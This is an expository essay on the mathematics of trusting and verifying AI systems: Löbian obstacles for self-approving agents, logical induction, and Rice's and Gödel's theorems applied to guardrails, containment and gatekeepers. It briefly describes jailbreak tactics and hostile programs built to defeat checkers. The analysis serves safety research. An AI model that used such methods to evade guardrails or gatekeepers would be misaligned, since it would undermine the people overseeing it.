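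Gentzen's principle is the same claim for a much longer ordering, called ε₀. Gentzen assigned each proof in Peano arithmetic a position in this ordering and showed that any proof of a contradiction could be turned into another proof of a contradiction with a lower position. Repeating this would give a countdown that never ends, which the principle rules out, so Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction. For each position below ε₀, Peano arithmetic can prove that every countdown from that position ends, but it can't prove the general statement that this holds for all of them.

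This is a case of changing the model. Gentzen assumed more than Hilbert would have allowed, and anyone who doubts arithmetic has to decide whether to accept the countdown principle.

Other mathematicians aimed instead for relative consistency proofs, which show that if one system is consistent, so is another. In the late 1930s Gödel proved that adding the axiom of choice and the continuum hypothesis to the usual axioms of set theory cannot create a contradiction. In 1963 Paul Cohen proved the same for the negation of the continuum hypothesis. A mathematician who already relies on set theory therefore runs no extra risk of contradiction by adopting any one of these axioms, though the results do not show that set theory itself is consistent.

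Part of mathematics also meets Hilbert's original demand. Harvey Friedman showed that if a system called WKL₀ proves that for every number *n* there is a number *m* with some property that a computer can check, then that statement also has a finitary proof. WKL₀ is strong enough to prove, for example, that a continuous function on a closed interval has a maximum. Stephen Simpson argued in 1988 that a large part of ordinary mathematics is therefore as secure as Hilbert wanted.

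### The Löbian obstacle

A person who relies on F presumably believes that whatever F proves is true. F can prove little of this belief. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if F proves □φ → φ, where □φ means "F proves φ", then F proves φ. By this result, known as Löb's theorem, F can prove "if F proves φ, then φ is true" only for statements it proves anyway. As before, the theorem applies when F has a listable set of axioms and enough arithmetic.

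Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second theorem. Suppose F proves □φ → φ, and add the negation of φ to F as a new axiom. The enlarged system proves that F does not prove φ. It also proves that if F does not prove φ, adding the negation of φ to F cannot cause a contradiction. The enlarged system therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it must be inconsistent. This means the negation of φ contradicts F, so F proves φ.

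In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described what this means for a machine that builds its own successors. They say such an agent "tiles", which LessWrong's *tiling agents* explains as creating new versions of itself, like a repeating pattern. The Löbian obstacle is the agent's inability to prove that these new versions can be trusted.

Suppose a program runs a dam and opens a gate only after F has proved that doing so will not flood the valley. The program must decide whether to install a faster version of itself that follows the same rule. It cannot work out which gates the new version will open, because that would take as long as making all the decisions itself. It has to use a general argument: the new version will open a gate only if F proves that this is safe, and what F proves is true, so whatever the new version opens will be safe.

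The second step requires F to prove, for each possible action, that if F proves the action safe then it is safe. By Löb's theorem, F would then prove that every action is safe, including those that flood the valley. If F proves only true statements, the program can't approve the new version, although the new version is just as careful as the old one.

The dam's engineers can still install the upgrade despite this obstacle. They can reason in a stronger system than F, or rely on F because it has never failed them. The obstacle matters for a machine that has to approve its successors alone and accepts only a proof.

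### Passing on a little less trust

One solution is to start with a stronger system. Let F₁ be F plus axioms stating that whatever F proves is true, let F₂ add the same axioms about F₁, and so on. A program that uses F₁₀ can approve a successor that uses F₉, which can approve one that uses F₈. If F₁₀ is sound, every gate they open is safe. But the program that uses F itself can't approve a successor of this kind, so the designer has to fix the number of generations in advance.

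Benya Fallenstein, another MIRI researcher, found an endless sequence of sound systems, each of which proves the next one consistent. One way to build it is to give system *n* the axiom "if none of the first *n* proofs in set theory ends in a contradiction, then system *n* + 1 is consistent". Each system can check those *n* proofs by calculation, so it concludes that the next system is consistent. If set theory is consistent, so are all these systems. None of them can prove that every system in the sequence is consistent, since that would include proving its own consistency.

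Consistency is enough to guarantee that the next system is right when it proves that some checkable event never happens. If the event did happen, the system could also prove that by calculation, and would be inconsistent. Consistency does not guarantee that the system is right when it proves that something eventually will happen, which is a liveness property. Yudkowsky's "procrastination paradox" illustrates the danger. An agent has to press a button at some point, but may wait until tomorrow if it can prove that tomorrow's version will make sure it gets pressed. If each version could fully trust the next, all of them would wait and none would ever press the button. Löb's theorem prevents agents from falsely concluding that the button will be pressed, so a designer who removes the obstacle completely would also remove this protection.

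### Truth with a margin of error

Tarski's theorem on truth is closely related to Gödel's. It states that a consistent language that can express arithmetic cannot contain a formula True such that every sentence φ is equivalent to True("φ"). If it did, one could construct a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true", which would be true if and only if it were not true.

MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes two standard responses. Logicians can restrict discussion of a language's truths to a second, richer language, or accept that some sentences are neither true nor false. The draft objects to the second response because the language cannot express which sentences these are, and because many ordinary statements about the language itself are among them.

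In their draft, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed using probability instead. P assigns a probability to every sentence in a language that contains a symbol for P. Whenever P(φ) lies strictly between two fractions *a* and *b*, P must give probability 1 to the sentence "P(φ) lies strictly between *a* and *b*".

Consider a sentence W that is equivalent to "P(W) is less than 0.3". If P(W) were below 0.3, P would have to assign probability 1 to that fact, and therefore to W. If P(W) were above 0.3, P would have to assign probability 1 to that fact, and therefore 0 to W. Both cases are contradictory, so P(W) must be exactly 0.3. P can assign probability 1 to P(W) lying between 0.2999 and 0.3001, or between any closer limits around 0.3, but not to P(W) equalling 0.3. It assigns probability 0.3 to P(W) being slightly below 0.3, and 0.7 to P(W) being 0.3 or slightly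 above. Christiano and his co-authors proved that some P meets their requirement for all sentences at once.

Their proof doesn't show how to compute P. It also has a stranger drawback. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic*, a post on the Alignment Forum, derives it from a sentence H equivalent to "P(H) is less than 1". If P(H) were less than 1, P would give probability 1 to that fact and therefore to H, which is a contradiction. So P(H) is 1, and P gives probability 1 to the statement that P(H) is less than 1. By the requirement, P also gives probability 1 to the statements that P(H) is more than 0.9, more than 0.99, and so on. Together, these mean P gives probability 1 to the statement that P(H) falls short of 1 by less than any ordinary fraction. No ordinary number does that, so P gives probability 0 to the whole numbers as people understand them. The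 post traces the problem to the rule that if infinitely many statements each have probability 1, then so does the claim that all of them are true, and it constructs an alternative without that rule.

P's ability to describe its own reliability is also limited. P satisfies the requirement when it is stated from outside P. But P must assign probability zero to the combination of its own coherence and a version of the requirement in P's own language, as *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* explains. Christiano and his co-authors had therefore found a way around Tarski's theorem, but had not shown that a machine could use it to approve a successor.

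### Reflective oracles

In 2015 Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano introduced randomness into the answers instead. They imagined programs that can toss coins and consult an oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about such programs. Each question is whether a given program outputs 1 with a probability above a given number *p*. That program may consult the same oracle.

A reflective oracle must answer yes if a program outputs 1 with probability above *p*, and no if the program outputs 0 with probability above 1 − *p*. Otherwise, it may answer at random. If the program always outputs 0 or 1, the oracle may answer at random only when the probability of outputting 1 is exactly *p*.

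Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with a probability above one half, then does the opposite of what the oracle answers. Always answering yes would be wrong because the program would output 0, and always answering no would be wrong because it would output 1. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, which is the case in which random answers are allowed. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that some oracle answers all such questions consistently.

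This lets agents reason about one another without an infinite regress. For example, two players in a guessing game can each ask the oracle which move will give a higher payoff, even though the other's move depends on the same oracle. The oracle's random answers then produce a Nash equilibrium.

These guarantees hold exactly, not only in the limit, but no computer can implement a reflective oracle. Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed in 2016 that a program can approximate one by producing guesses that eventually converge on its answers. There is no general way to tell when a guess is good enough. The agents also have to consult the same oracle, and different reflective oracles can lead them to different equilibria.

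### Logical induction

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues replaced proof with probabilities that a program can compute. They started from the problem that ordinary probability theory leaves no room for uncertainty about mathematics. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

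"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement is worth a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 50 per cent is a price of 50 cents. Each day, a slow theorem-prover adds to its list of proved statements, and the reasoner sets new prices. Simple programs called traders buy and sell shares at those prices. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

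Suppose a program only outputs 0, 1 or 2, but F cannot prove this in general and can confirm each output only by a long calculation. If the price of "the output for input *n* is 0, 1 or 2" kept falling below 90 cents on day *n*, a trader could buy each time, wait for the confirmation and collect a dollar. Since no efficient trader can keep doing this, the price must approach a dollar, long before the theorem-prover reaches each case. If late digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" similarly approaches 10 cents.

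Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm for setting the prices. Each day it combines a growing collection of traders into one mixture, limiting how much each can lose. It then looks for prices at which the mixture can gain at most a tiny amount, whichever statements turn out to be true. Such prices exist because traders' orders must vary continuously with prices.

When each day's sentence amounts to "the logical inductor assigns this sentence a probability below 0.5 today", the probabilities it assigns to those sentences converge to 0.5. The logical inductor also assigns probabilities near 1 to statements that F has no proof of a contradiction below a given length, even if that length grows from day to day as fast as any computable function. The probability of "F is consistent", which covers proofs of every length, stays below 1 even in the limit, because F can't prove it.

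*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of this work, explains what replaces "whatever I prove is true". Roughly, if a logical inductor learns that it will later give a statement a probability above *p*, it should give that statement a probability of at least *p* now. This rule has to be loosened slightly because of sentences like "I will later give this sentence a probability below *p*". Learning that the later probability is above *p* shows that the sentence is false, so the logical inductor should not give it a probability of at least *p*. The theorem therefore allows the logical inductor only imprecise knowledge of its later probabilities.

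These guarantees all concern the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor would still be one if someone replaced all its probabilities with zero on day 23, or on any finite number of days. In Alpern and Schneider's terms, being a logical inductor is a pure liveness property, since no finite series of mistakes can violate it. The dam program's original rule, never to open a gate without a proof, was a safety property. Replacing proof with logical induction therefore gives up safety, which the designers of Paxos kept. A logical inductor could be badly wrong about a gate on the day it matters and still meet its definition.

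No computable rule can give, for every provable statement, a day after which its probability stays within a chosen distance of 1, so we can't know in general how long to wait for the probabilities to settle. If such a rule existed, a program could use it to determine whether F proves any given statement φ. The program would search for a proof of φ and, at the same time, for a day after the rule's deadline on which φ's probability was still too low. If F does not prove φ, φ's probability stays below 1 in the limit, so the second search succeeds for a small enough distance. One of the searches would always finish, so the program would solve a problem known to be unsolvable.

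Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". It uses resources inefficiently, and it assigns probabilities but doesn't choose actions. Using it to approve successors is a further problem, discussed in a later post listed on LessWrong, "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard".

Some researchers doubt that the obstacle needs solving first. One commenter on *seeking collaborators*, an Alignment Forum post about this line of research, favours assuming that the learning algorithm has a fixed top level the AI does not rewrite. Such an AI could still become very capable, and it might be easier to argue that it would have desirable properties.

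In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. Current self-modifying systems don't require such a proof. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues study coding agents that edit their own code. Earlier systems of this kind favoured the versions that scored highest on programming benchmarks, but Wang and colleagues found that an agent's score can be a poor guide to how well it will go on improving itself. Löb's theorem is no obstacle to such agents because they don't have to prove that their changes are worthwhile. But if benchmark scores are the only check, nothing in the procedure rules out a version that scores well and does harm.

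### What Gödel's theorems imply for AI safety

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) claims to extend Gödel's first theorem to guardrails, the filters that stop an AI model from answering harmful requests. The paper concludes that for any policy, some prompts will get past the guardrails. It considers a checker that confirms a statement only if it is true and comes with a valid proof, and shows that there are truths the checker never confirms.

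The proof follows Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Gödel's theorem. It uses statements of the form "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n*", where *n* is a fixed large number and *x* is a prompt that the policy blocks. Only finitely many programs have length *n* or less, but there are infinitely many blocked prompts, because anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt by adding a harmless introduction. So the statement is true for all but finitely many blocked prompts.

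Suppose the checker confirmed one of these statements. A program could search through the blocked prompts and all possible proofs until it found the first confirmation, then output that prompt. The program would need a fixed amount of code plus the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* binary digits to write. For large *n*, the program would be much shorter than *n* binary digits, which contradicts the statement the checker confirmed.

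This argument works, but the unprovable truth is about the length of computer programs, not about whether a prompt is harmful or whether a guardrail stops it. A guardrail that blocks every prompt still has unprovable truths of this kind. The proof even defines its prompts as ones that the policy blocks, and its search program has to be able to list them.

Vassilev also offers a version for real models, which limit prompt length. Its proof allows for the possibility that short programs can produce all the blocked prompts. In that case, the supposedly true statement is false and the checker is right not to confirm it, but the paper still counts the case as satisfying the theorem.

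The paper has better evidence that guardrails fail. It describes attackers who hide a request in a role-play or escalate gradually over a conversation, and cites a large public competition in which attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. Vassilev recommends that developers keep searching for new attacks and update their policies to cover them, which is sensible advice that doesn't depend on Gödel's theorem.

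Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, makes the more careful claim that for any formal system F adequate for reasoning about a general AI, some safety properties hold but F cannot prove them. This is correct, and the dam gives an example. Suppose a program checks the proofs in F one after another and opens every gate if it ever finds a contradiction. If F is consistent, the program never floods the valley, but F cannot prove that it never does, because that would amount to proving Con(F).

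But the example depends on a program designed to cause the problem. A program that keeps every gate shut is also safe, and F can easily prove that it is. Gödel's theorem shows that for every F there is some safe program whose safety F cannot prove, but it does not show that the particular program an engineer is working on is one of them. To show that, someone would have to derive Con(F), or another statement that F cannot prove, from the safety of that program, as the example does. Neither paper does this for any AI system.

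Even for the program that searches for contradictions, the engineers can make the proof immediate by adding Con(F) to F as an axiom. They were already relying on F to determine which gates were safe, so accepting the axiom adds very little to what they believe.

Gumbau Mezquita concedes that an exhaustive search can settle whether any one fixed, finite system is safe, although the search may take impossibly long. The paper's broader conclusions are about a single procedure that has to work for every system, and they rely on Rice's theorem as well as Gödel's.

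## Rice's theorem and the claim that alignment cannot be verified

Rice's theorem limits procedures that read a program and answer a yes-or-no question about what it does. It builds on an older result about the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop when run on a given input. In 1936 Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that the halting problem is undecidable, meaning no single procedure answers it correctly for every program and input.

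Suppose such a procedure existed. A programmer could use it to write a program, G, that takes any program's code and determines whether that program would stop if given its own code as input. G then runs forever if the answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "runs forever". The procedure's answer about G is therefore wrong when G receives its own code.

Running a program long enough will show that it stops, if it does, but waiting never shows that a program will run forever. No other finite evidence can show this in every case either. If it could, a computer could solve the halting problem by running the program and searching for the evidence at the same time, until either the program stopped or the evidence turned up.

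In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost everything else people want to know about what programs compute. His theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, and that depends only on which answers a program gives to which inputs. No procedure can determine, for every program, whether it has such a property.

To prove the theorem, suppose a program that never answers lacks a given property, and let Q be a program that has it. For any program P, we can write a new program that silently runs P and, if P stops, behaves exactly like Q. The new program has the property if P stops, and otherwise it never answers and so lacks the property. A procedure that could always tell whether a program has the property would therefore solve the halting problem. If the program that never answers has the property, the same argument works with a Q that lacks it.

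The construction works for actions as well as answers. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) uses the plan "solve this puzzle, then open the safe", which is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. One version checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, and there is none below 4 × 10^18. The program is short and easy to read, but nobody could determine whether it was safe because the conjecture was still unresolved when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026.

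### How engineers verify programs

Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that always finishes, is always right and covers every program. Most verification tools give up covering every program. They are one-sided checks, which approve a program only if it has the desired property but give no verdict on some programs that have it.

Abstract interpretation is a common way to build such a check. The tool calculates a range that must contain every possible value, instead of running the program on each input. Suppose a program reads a water level *x* between 0 and 10 metres and sets a pump's speed to *x* − *x*/2. The true speed lies between 0 and 5. A simple range check treats the two terms as unrelated, so it subtracts a value between 0 and 5 from a value between 0 and 10 and gets a range of −5 to 10. This is enough to confirm that the speed never exceeds 12, but not that the pump never runs backwards.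 The programmer can fix this by writing *x*/2 instead.

To show that a program stops, termination provers look for a whole number that falls each time a loop repeats and can't go below zero. A loop that halves a number, rounding down, until it reaches 0 passes this test. The Collatz loop halves a number if it's even, or triples it and adds one if it's odd, until it reaches 1. This number can go up as well as down, and Pérez-Acle lists whether the loop always stops as another open problem.

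Other designers restrict which programs people may submit or how much computation those programs may use. Linux accepts small extension programs, written for a system called eBPF, only if a verifier can prove them safe. Ethereum, a blockchain that runs its users' programs, gives each transaction a computing budget and stops it when the budget runs out. With proof-carrying code, whoever supplies a program must also supply a proof that it is safe. Finding the proof may be very hard, but the recipient only has to check it.

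A one-sided check replaces the goal of classifying every program with that of never approving an unsafe one, which still rules out the original danger. Paxos reflects a similar choice, since it guarantees agreement but not progress. A check that rejects every program also never approves an unsafe one, so the value of a one-sided check depends on how many useful programs it approves.

### Containing a superintelligence

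*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the puzzle construction to AI. Containment, as the paper defines it, requires a procedure that takes any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly determines whether running the program on that input would harm people. A controller then blocks the harmful runs and allows all the others. The theorem covers the class of all programs and has the usual form, that every candidate procedure fails on some program and input. The failing case is a program that runs a puzzle and then harms people if the puzzle stops.

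This proof is correct, but it is not yet about a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best human minds. To connect the two, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any program, might receive any program as input, and can perform at least one harmful action.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replies that engineers examine particular programs, not arbitrary ones. They have even verified that an operating system was implemented correctly. Designers could also build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, since the problems people want it to solve are not arbitrary.

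An AI that can run any program may still be easy to verify. Suppose a dam's control computer lets engineers run any calculation they like, but no calculation can send a command to the gates. A short proof then shows that no calculation can open a gate. Rice's theorem applies only if the result of an arbitrary calculation can trigger the harmful act. That may well be true of an AI agent that writes and runs its own code, unless its designers put a barrier between the code and the act.

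The paper's title also goes further than the theorem. A controller that blocks everything contains any program, and fails the requirement only because it must also allow every harmless run. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss this option and object that it would give up the benefits of a superintelligence. They conclude that at best a small, positive error rate will remain, but with a one-sided check, all the errors can be refusals of harmless runs. The theorem gives even less support to the headline of the Max Planck Society's announcement, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*.

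One example that Alfonseca and colleagues used is now evidence against their view. The busy beaver problem is to find how much a simple machine with a given number of internal states can write before it stops. They noted that nobody had managed to prove that about 40 five-state machines run forever, and argued that a superintelligence would be much harder to judge. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge determined which five-state machines stop, and a computer checked the proof. The collaboration covered all the five-state machines by combining methods, although no method works for machines of every size.

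### Machines that must halt

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) considers inner alignment, which is whether a model meets an objective that its designers have already specified. An earlier version, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), gives the details. A program called the judge takes an input and the model's output and approves or rejects the pair. A model is aligned if the judge would approve its output for every input. The class of models is again all programs, and the claim that no single verifier is right about every model follows from Rice's theorem.

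Melo and colleagues stress that this result applies to arbitrary models. They propose building AI systems from parts proven to be aligned and combining those parts only through operations proven to preserve alignment. For example, if a model's output should be a probability, a final step can force it to be between 0 and 1, whatever the rest of the model does.

This is sound advice, but the proof about the operations is often the hard part. One program might read a password file without sharing its contents, and another might post any text it receives to a public website. Each could be harmless alone, but connecting them would publish the passwords.

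Their second proposal is to require that the system always halt. An ordinary neural network does, because it performs a fixed number of operations for each input. A language model that writes until it produces an end marker might not, so developers set a maximum length. An agent that calls the model repeatedly needs another limit. Once the output is complete, the judge can inspect it and replace it with an approved default if necessary.

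Melo and colleagues claim that guaranteed halting makes alignment and other properties decidable. This is true if the number of possible inputs is also finite, but not otherwise. Consider a program, adapted from one of Pérez-Acle's constructions, that receives a whole number *n* and works on a puzzle for *n* steps. It opens a safe if it has solved the puzzle by then, and otherwise reports that it found nothing. The program halts on every input, but it opens the safe on some input exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so whether such programs can ever open the safe is still undecidable.

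If inputs have a fixed length, a verifier can in principle try them all. A ten-character prompt, at eight bits per character, has about 10^24 possible values. Melo and colleagues accept that the search may be impractical and suggest instead examining the regions into which a network divides its inputs.

Halting also does not imply harmlessness. An agent limited to a thousand steps can empty a bank account in the first ten. A time limit does prevent a system from acting long after its task should have ended, unless the system has started another program that keeps running. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that halting does not guarantee alignment, so "resolve" in their published title is too strong.

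The approved default is a better safeguard because it keeps every rejected output from taking effect. But it depends on a judge that recognizes harmful outputs, and they acknowledge that defining such a judge is the main difficulty in practice. A judge that looks at one output at a time could also approve each step of a plan that is harmful as a whole. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) surveys both the theoretical limits and the practical failures of the filters that developers use today.

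### All finite computers, and computers that change

Real computers are finite, so a verifier could in principle check every state of one. Gumbau Mezquita replies to Melo and colleagues that this is not enough, because a self-modifying AI could end up on any finite configuration of hardware. Verification would then require a procedure that determines whether a given safety condition holds on all finite configurations, of any size, and every procedure fails for at least one condition.

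The result rests on a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 about statements describing finite structures, which are finite collections of objects with relations between them. Such a structure can serve as a complete log of a computation that stops. For any program, one can therefore write a statement that is true in some finite structure exactly when the program stops. The negation of that statement is true in every finite structure exactly when the program runs forever, so a procedure that could recognize all statements true in every finite structure would solve the halting problem.

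Putting a limit on each computer therefore does not help if the question covers all possible limits. But people often prove things about systems of every size without a general procedure. For instance, the proof that Paxos never chooses two values covers any number of acceptors. Trakhtenbrot's theorem, like Gödel's, does not rule out the proof an engineer needs.

Gumbau Mezquita also claims that no algorithm can determine whether a system known to be safe now will still be safe after it next self-modifies. This does not follow from the theorem behind it, and it is false in the paper's own example. In that example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the modification turns any program into one that answers no input except possibly 0. The modified program is never safe, so anyone who knows that a program is safe now can predict that the modification will make it unsafe. No algorithm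 can determine in general whether the original program was safe.

The paper's wider conclusion is that only systems that have stopped changing what they compute can have lasting safety certificates. Suppose the dam's program improves its flood forecasts every day, but runs inside a fixed shell that blocks every command to open a gate. One proof about the shell covers all future versions of the program, as long as the program cannot alter the shell. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the permitted changes can avoid the theorem, but counts this as a loss of generality. How much this loss matters depends on the restriction. A dam that can never open its gates is not much use, but one whose shell allows only openings below a fixed limit might be useful.

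### Sound, complete and fast

Agarwal (2026) claims in *No Certificate for Alignment* that no verifier of alignment over an unlimited range of inputs can be at once sound (it never certifies a misaligned system), complete (it certifies every aligned one) and tractable (its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the system). Agarwal gives two independent reasons, one about computation and one about evidence.

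The computational argument covers two classes of network. For feedforward networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, checking a property for all inputs is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no method is fast on every such network. For networks that can carry out any computation, Rice's theorem makes the question undecidable. Agarwal notes that deployed language models are not in the second class, because they have fixed context windows and finite numerical precision.

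Even very small networks can have undecidable properties if they run in a loop without limit. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) considers ReLU networks four units wide, with each output fed back as the next input. Estimating the worst output to within less than 1/4 is undecidable if the loop has no time limit. With a limit, a computer can find the answer, though this may still take too long. An agent that repeatedly calls a language model is also a loop, so a fixed limit on its steps and memory affects what anyone can prove about it.

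Agarwal's argument about evidence is weaker. It starts from the claim that a fast verifier can test only finitely many inputs. Agarwal illustrates this with a system that receives a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold θ. The system counts as aligned if it outputs 1 for at least 95 per cent of the range, so θ must be at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between the two thresholds. A verifier that tests only other inputs can't tell the aligned system from the misaligned one.

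But a verifier that knows the requirement would test 0.05, where the two systems give different outputs. It could also read θ and compare it with 0.05, which is sound, complete and fast for every system in the example. Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself, including its parameters, but the proof treats the verifier as if it could only try inputs and observe outputs. The argument does establish a limit on that kind of testing.

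Agarwal's own experiment shows what reading the parameters can achieve. Agarwal trained a network with two inputs, 32 ReLU units and one output to return at least 0.5 whenever both inputs are between 0.5 and 1. A range check of the kind described above, called interval bound propagation, certified squares covering up to 49 per cent of this region but was inconclusive on the largest ones. One quick calculation covered all of the infinitely many inputs in each certified square, though Agarwal presents the result as confirmation of the impossibility.

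The check may also have failed on the full region because the network breaks the rule somewhere in it. The network was right on only 95 per cent of a grid of test points. An exact method could determine whether it breaks the rule. The 32 units divide the plane into at most 529 pieces, and the output is linear on each, so checking the corners of the pieces within the region would be enough. Networks with billions of parameters have far too many pieces for this method.

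Agarwal offers a useful rule that developers making safety claims should state which of the three properties they have relaxed, what their guarantee covers and what it leaves out. Großmann reads these theorems as worst-case results that do not rule out verifying restricted systems, but adds that rare failures can accumulate when people use a system millions of times.

### Which rules finite evidence can confirm

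Pérez-Acle starts from a more practical situation. An AI assistant submits programs, and a gatekeeper must decide from the code whether each one may run. The gatekeeper knows the rules exactly and may take as long as necessary, but must support each decision with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The programs can perform any computation, with no limit on time or memory.

| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
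|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

The first rule is a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense. If a program opens the safe, the number of steps it takes is evidence of the violation, and anyone can check it by running the program for that many steps. Not every program that obeys the rule can have checkable evidence of compliance, because such evidence would also show which puzzles have no solution.

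For the second rule, the gatekeeper compares the complete reports that a program would publish for two possible secrets. A difference at the third line proves a leak. But if one report has three lines and the other only two so far, the program may have finished the shorter one, which would be a leak, or it may just be slow. No finite wait settles this in every case. The third rule has a similar problem, since an unanswered request may still get an answer, and a program that has answered a thousand requests may not answer the next.

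Pérez-Acle then proves a general theorem for rules about what a program visibly does. Evidence can confirm every case of compliance if and only if every compliant program has a finite record that establishes compliance whatever the program does later, and a computer can list all such records. The same holds for violations. It follows that evidence cannot confirm both every case of compliance and every violation, unless the rule permits everything or forbids everything. A program that never does anything visible either complies with the rule or violates it. Evidence cannot confirm every program in the same category as this one, because a program that has done nothing so far may later act in a way that puts it in the other category.

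Pérez-Acle advises people who want checkable rules to require a visible act, such as publishing a signed statement before doing anything else. Evidence can confirm that a program published the statement, but the program could then open the safe. Replacing "never open the safe" with such a rule would abandon the requirement, unless we have another reason to think that programs that publish the statement are harmless.

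Any set of rules that never approves an unsafe program also fails to approve some safe program of about its own length. This program searches for evidence that the rules approve it, and does something unsafe if it finds any. The search never succeeds, because success would mean the rules had approved an unsafe program, so the program is safe but never approved. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple checkers with between 64 and 409 characters of code, and each program was about 940 characters longer than its checker.

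Randomization does not help here, although Ben-Or used it to get around the FLP theorem. Suppose a randomized gatekeeper gave the right answer with probability at least 2/3 for every program. A computer could simulate the gatekeeper on all possible coin tosses, adding up the probability of each answer until one exceeded 1/2. That answer would always be right, so the simulation would be a deterministic decision procedure, which Rice's theorem rules out.

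### What a time limit costs

A time limit changes the rule to something like "do not open the safe within the first million steps". A gatekeeper can always check whether a program follows this rule by running it for a million steps in a sandbox, where it cannot affect anything outside. The new rule prevents the danger only if the real system also stops the program at the limit. Otherwise, the program could open the safe one step later.

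Pérez-Acle proves that studying the code cannot make an always correct gatekeeper much faster on every program. The proof uses a program that runs a copy of the gatekeeper on the program's own code, then does the opposite of the verdict. If the verdict arrives well before the limit, it is wrong. An always correct gatekeeper must therefore spend about the whole time allowed on this program, even though the program is short.

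Finite memory leads to the same problem. A deterministic program with *m* bits of memory has 2^*m* possible states, so after that many steps it has either stopped or repeated a state. With 300 bits, there are more states than atoms in the observable universe. A sandbox is often simpler because it can block the forbidden operation when the program attempts it, so nobody has to predict whether it will.

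### A list between what must run and what must not

The gatekeeper may not need a verdict on every program. If it must admit certain programs and refuse certain others, it needs a checkable list that contains all of the first group and none of the second. The list can include or omit the remaining safe programs.

Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper who always reaches a decision can meet both obligations exactly when such a list exists and its membership is decidable. If the gatekeeper may leave some programs waiting forever, it is enough that evidence can confirm that each program on the list belongs there. In a simple example, the gatekeeper must admit all two-instruction programs that load a number and return it. It can recognize these programs by reading them, and none of them opens the safe. The eBPF verifier works the same way on a larger scale.

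Whether this approach avoids the theorem depends on which programs the gatekeeper must admit. No suitable list exists if it must admit every safe program, but the list may be easy to write if it has to admit only programs in a standard form.

A crude list can reject many safe machines. Pérez-Acle examined every machine of a simple kind with three, four or five internal states, including more than five million with five. The list for safe machines admitted only those without the forbidden operation. It never admitted an unsafe machine, but the proportion of safe machines it admitted fell from 71.9 per cent with three states to 47.3 per cent with five. Machines this small can be classified exactly, so the list rejected safe machines because it was too simple, not because of undecidability.

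### Random programs and hostile ones

Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs to see how often the theoretical obstacle arises, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6 per cent were unsafe, and most of those opened the safe almost immediately. The results exclude programs whose behaviour Pérez-Acle could not determine.

A test that ran each program for 8 steps missed none of the unsafe programs of length 4, but it missed 30.2 per cent of those of length 24. At length 24, a 16-step test missed 2.9 per cent and a 32-step test missed 0.2 per cent. A 64-step test missed two unsafe programs in the whole collection, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. For any fixed test there are longer programs that it gets wrong, but a random program is rarely one of them.

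Tests of the confidentiality rule wrongly rejected up to 0.37 per cent of the compliant programs, depending on length, and running the tests for longer did not remove these errors. Pérez-Acle found that each of these programs published the same endless report for both secrets, but at different speeds, so one report was longer than the other whenever the test stopped.

Programs written to defeat a gatekeeper gave very different results. Pérez-Acle tested eight gatekeepers, each against a program that ran a copy of that gatekeeper and did the opposite of its verdict. The gatekeeper that ran the program for the full time allowed was right under every time limit. The other seven were wrong every time, including one that ran the program for half the time and one that searched its code for the forbidden operation.

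These errors are not equally serious. The gatekeeper that looked for the forbidden operation always refused the hostile program, which then did nothing, so its error was refusing a program that turned out to be harmless. The gatekeeper that approved everything was also wrong every time, but the program it approved opened the safe.

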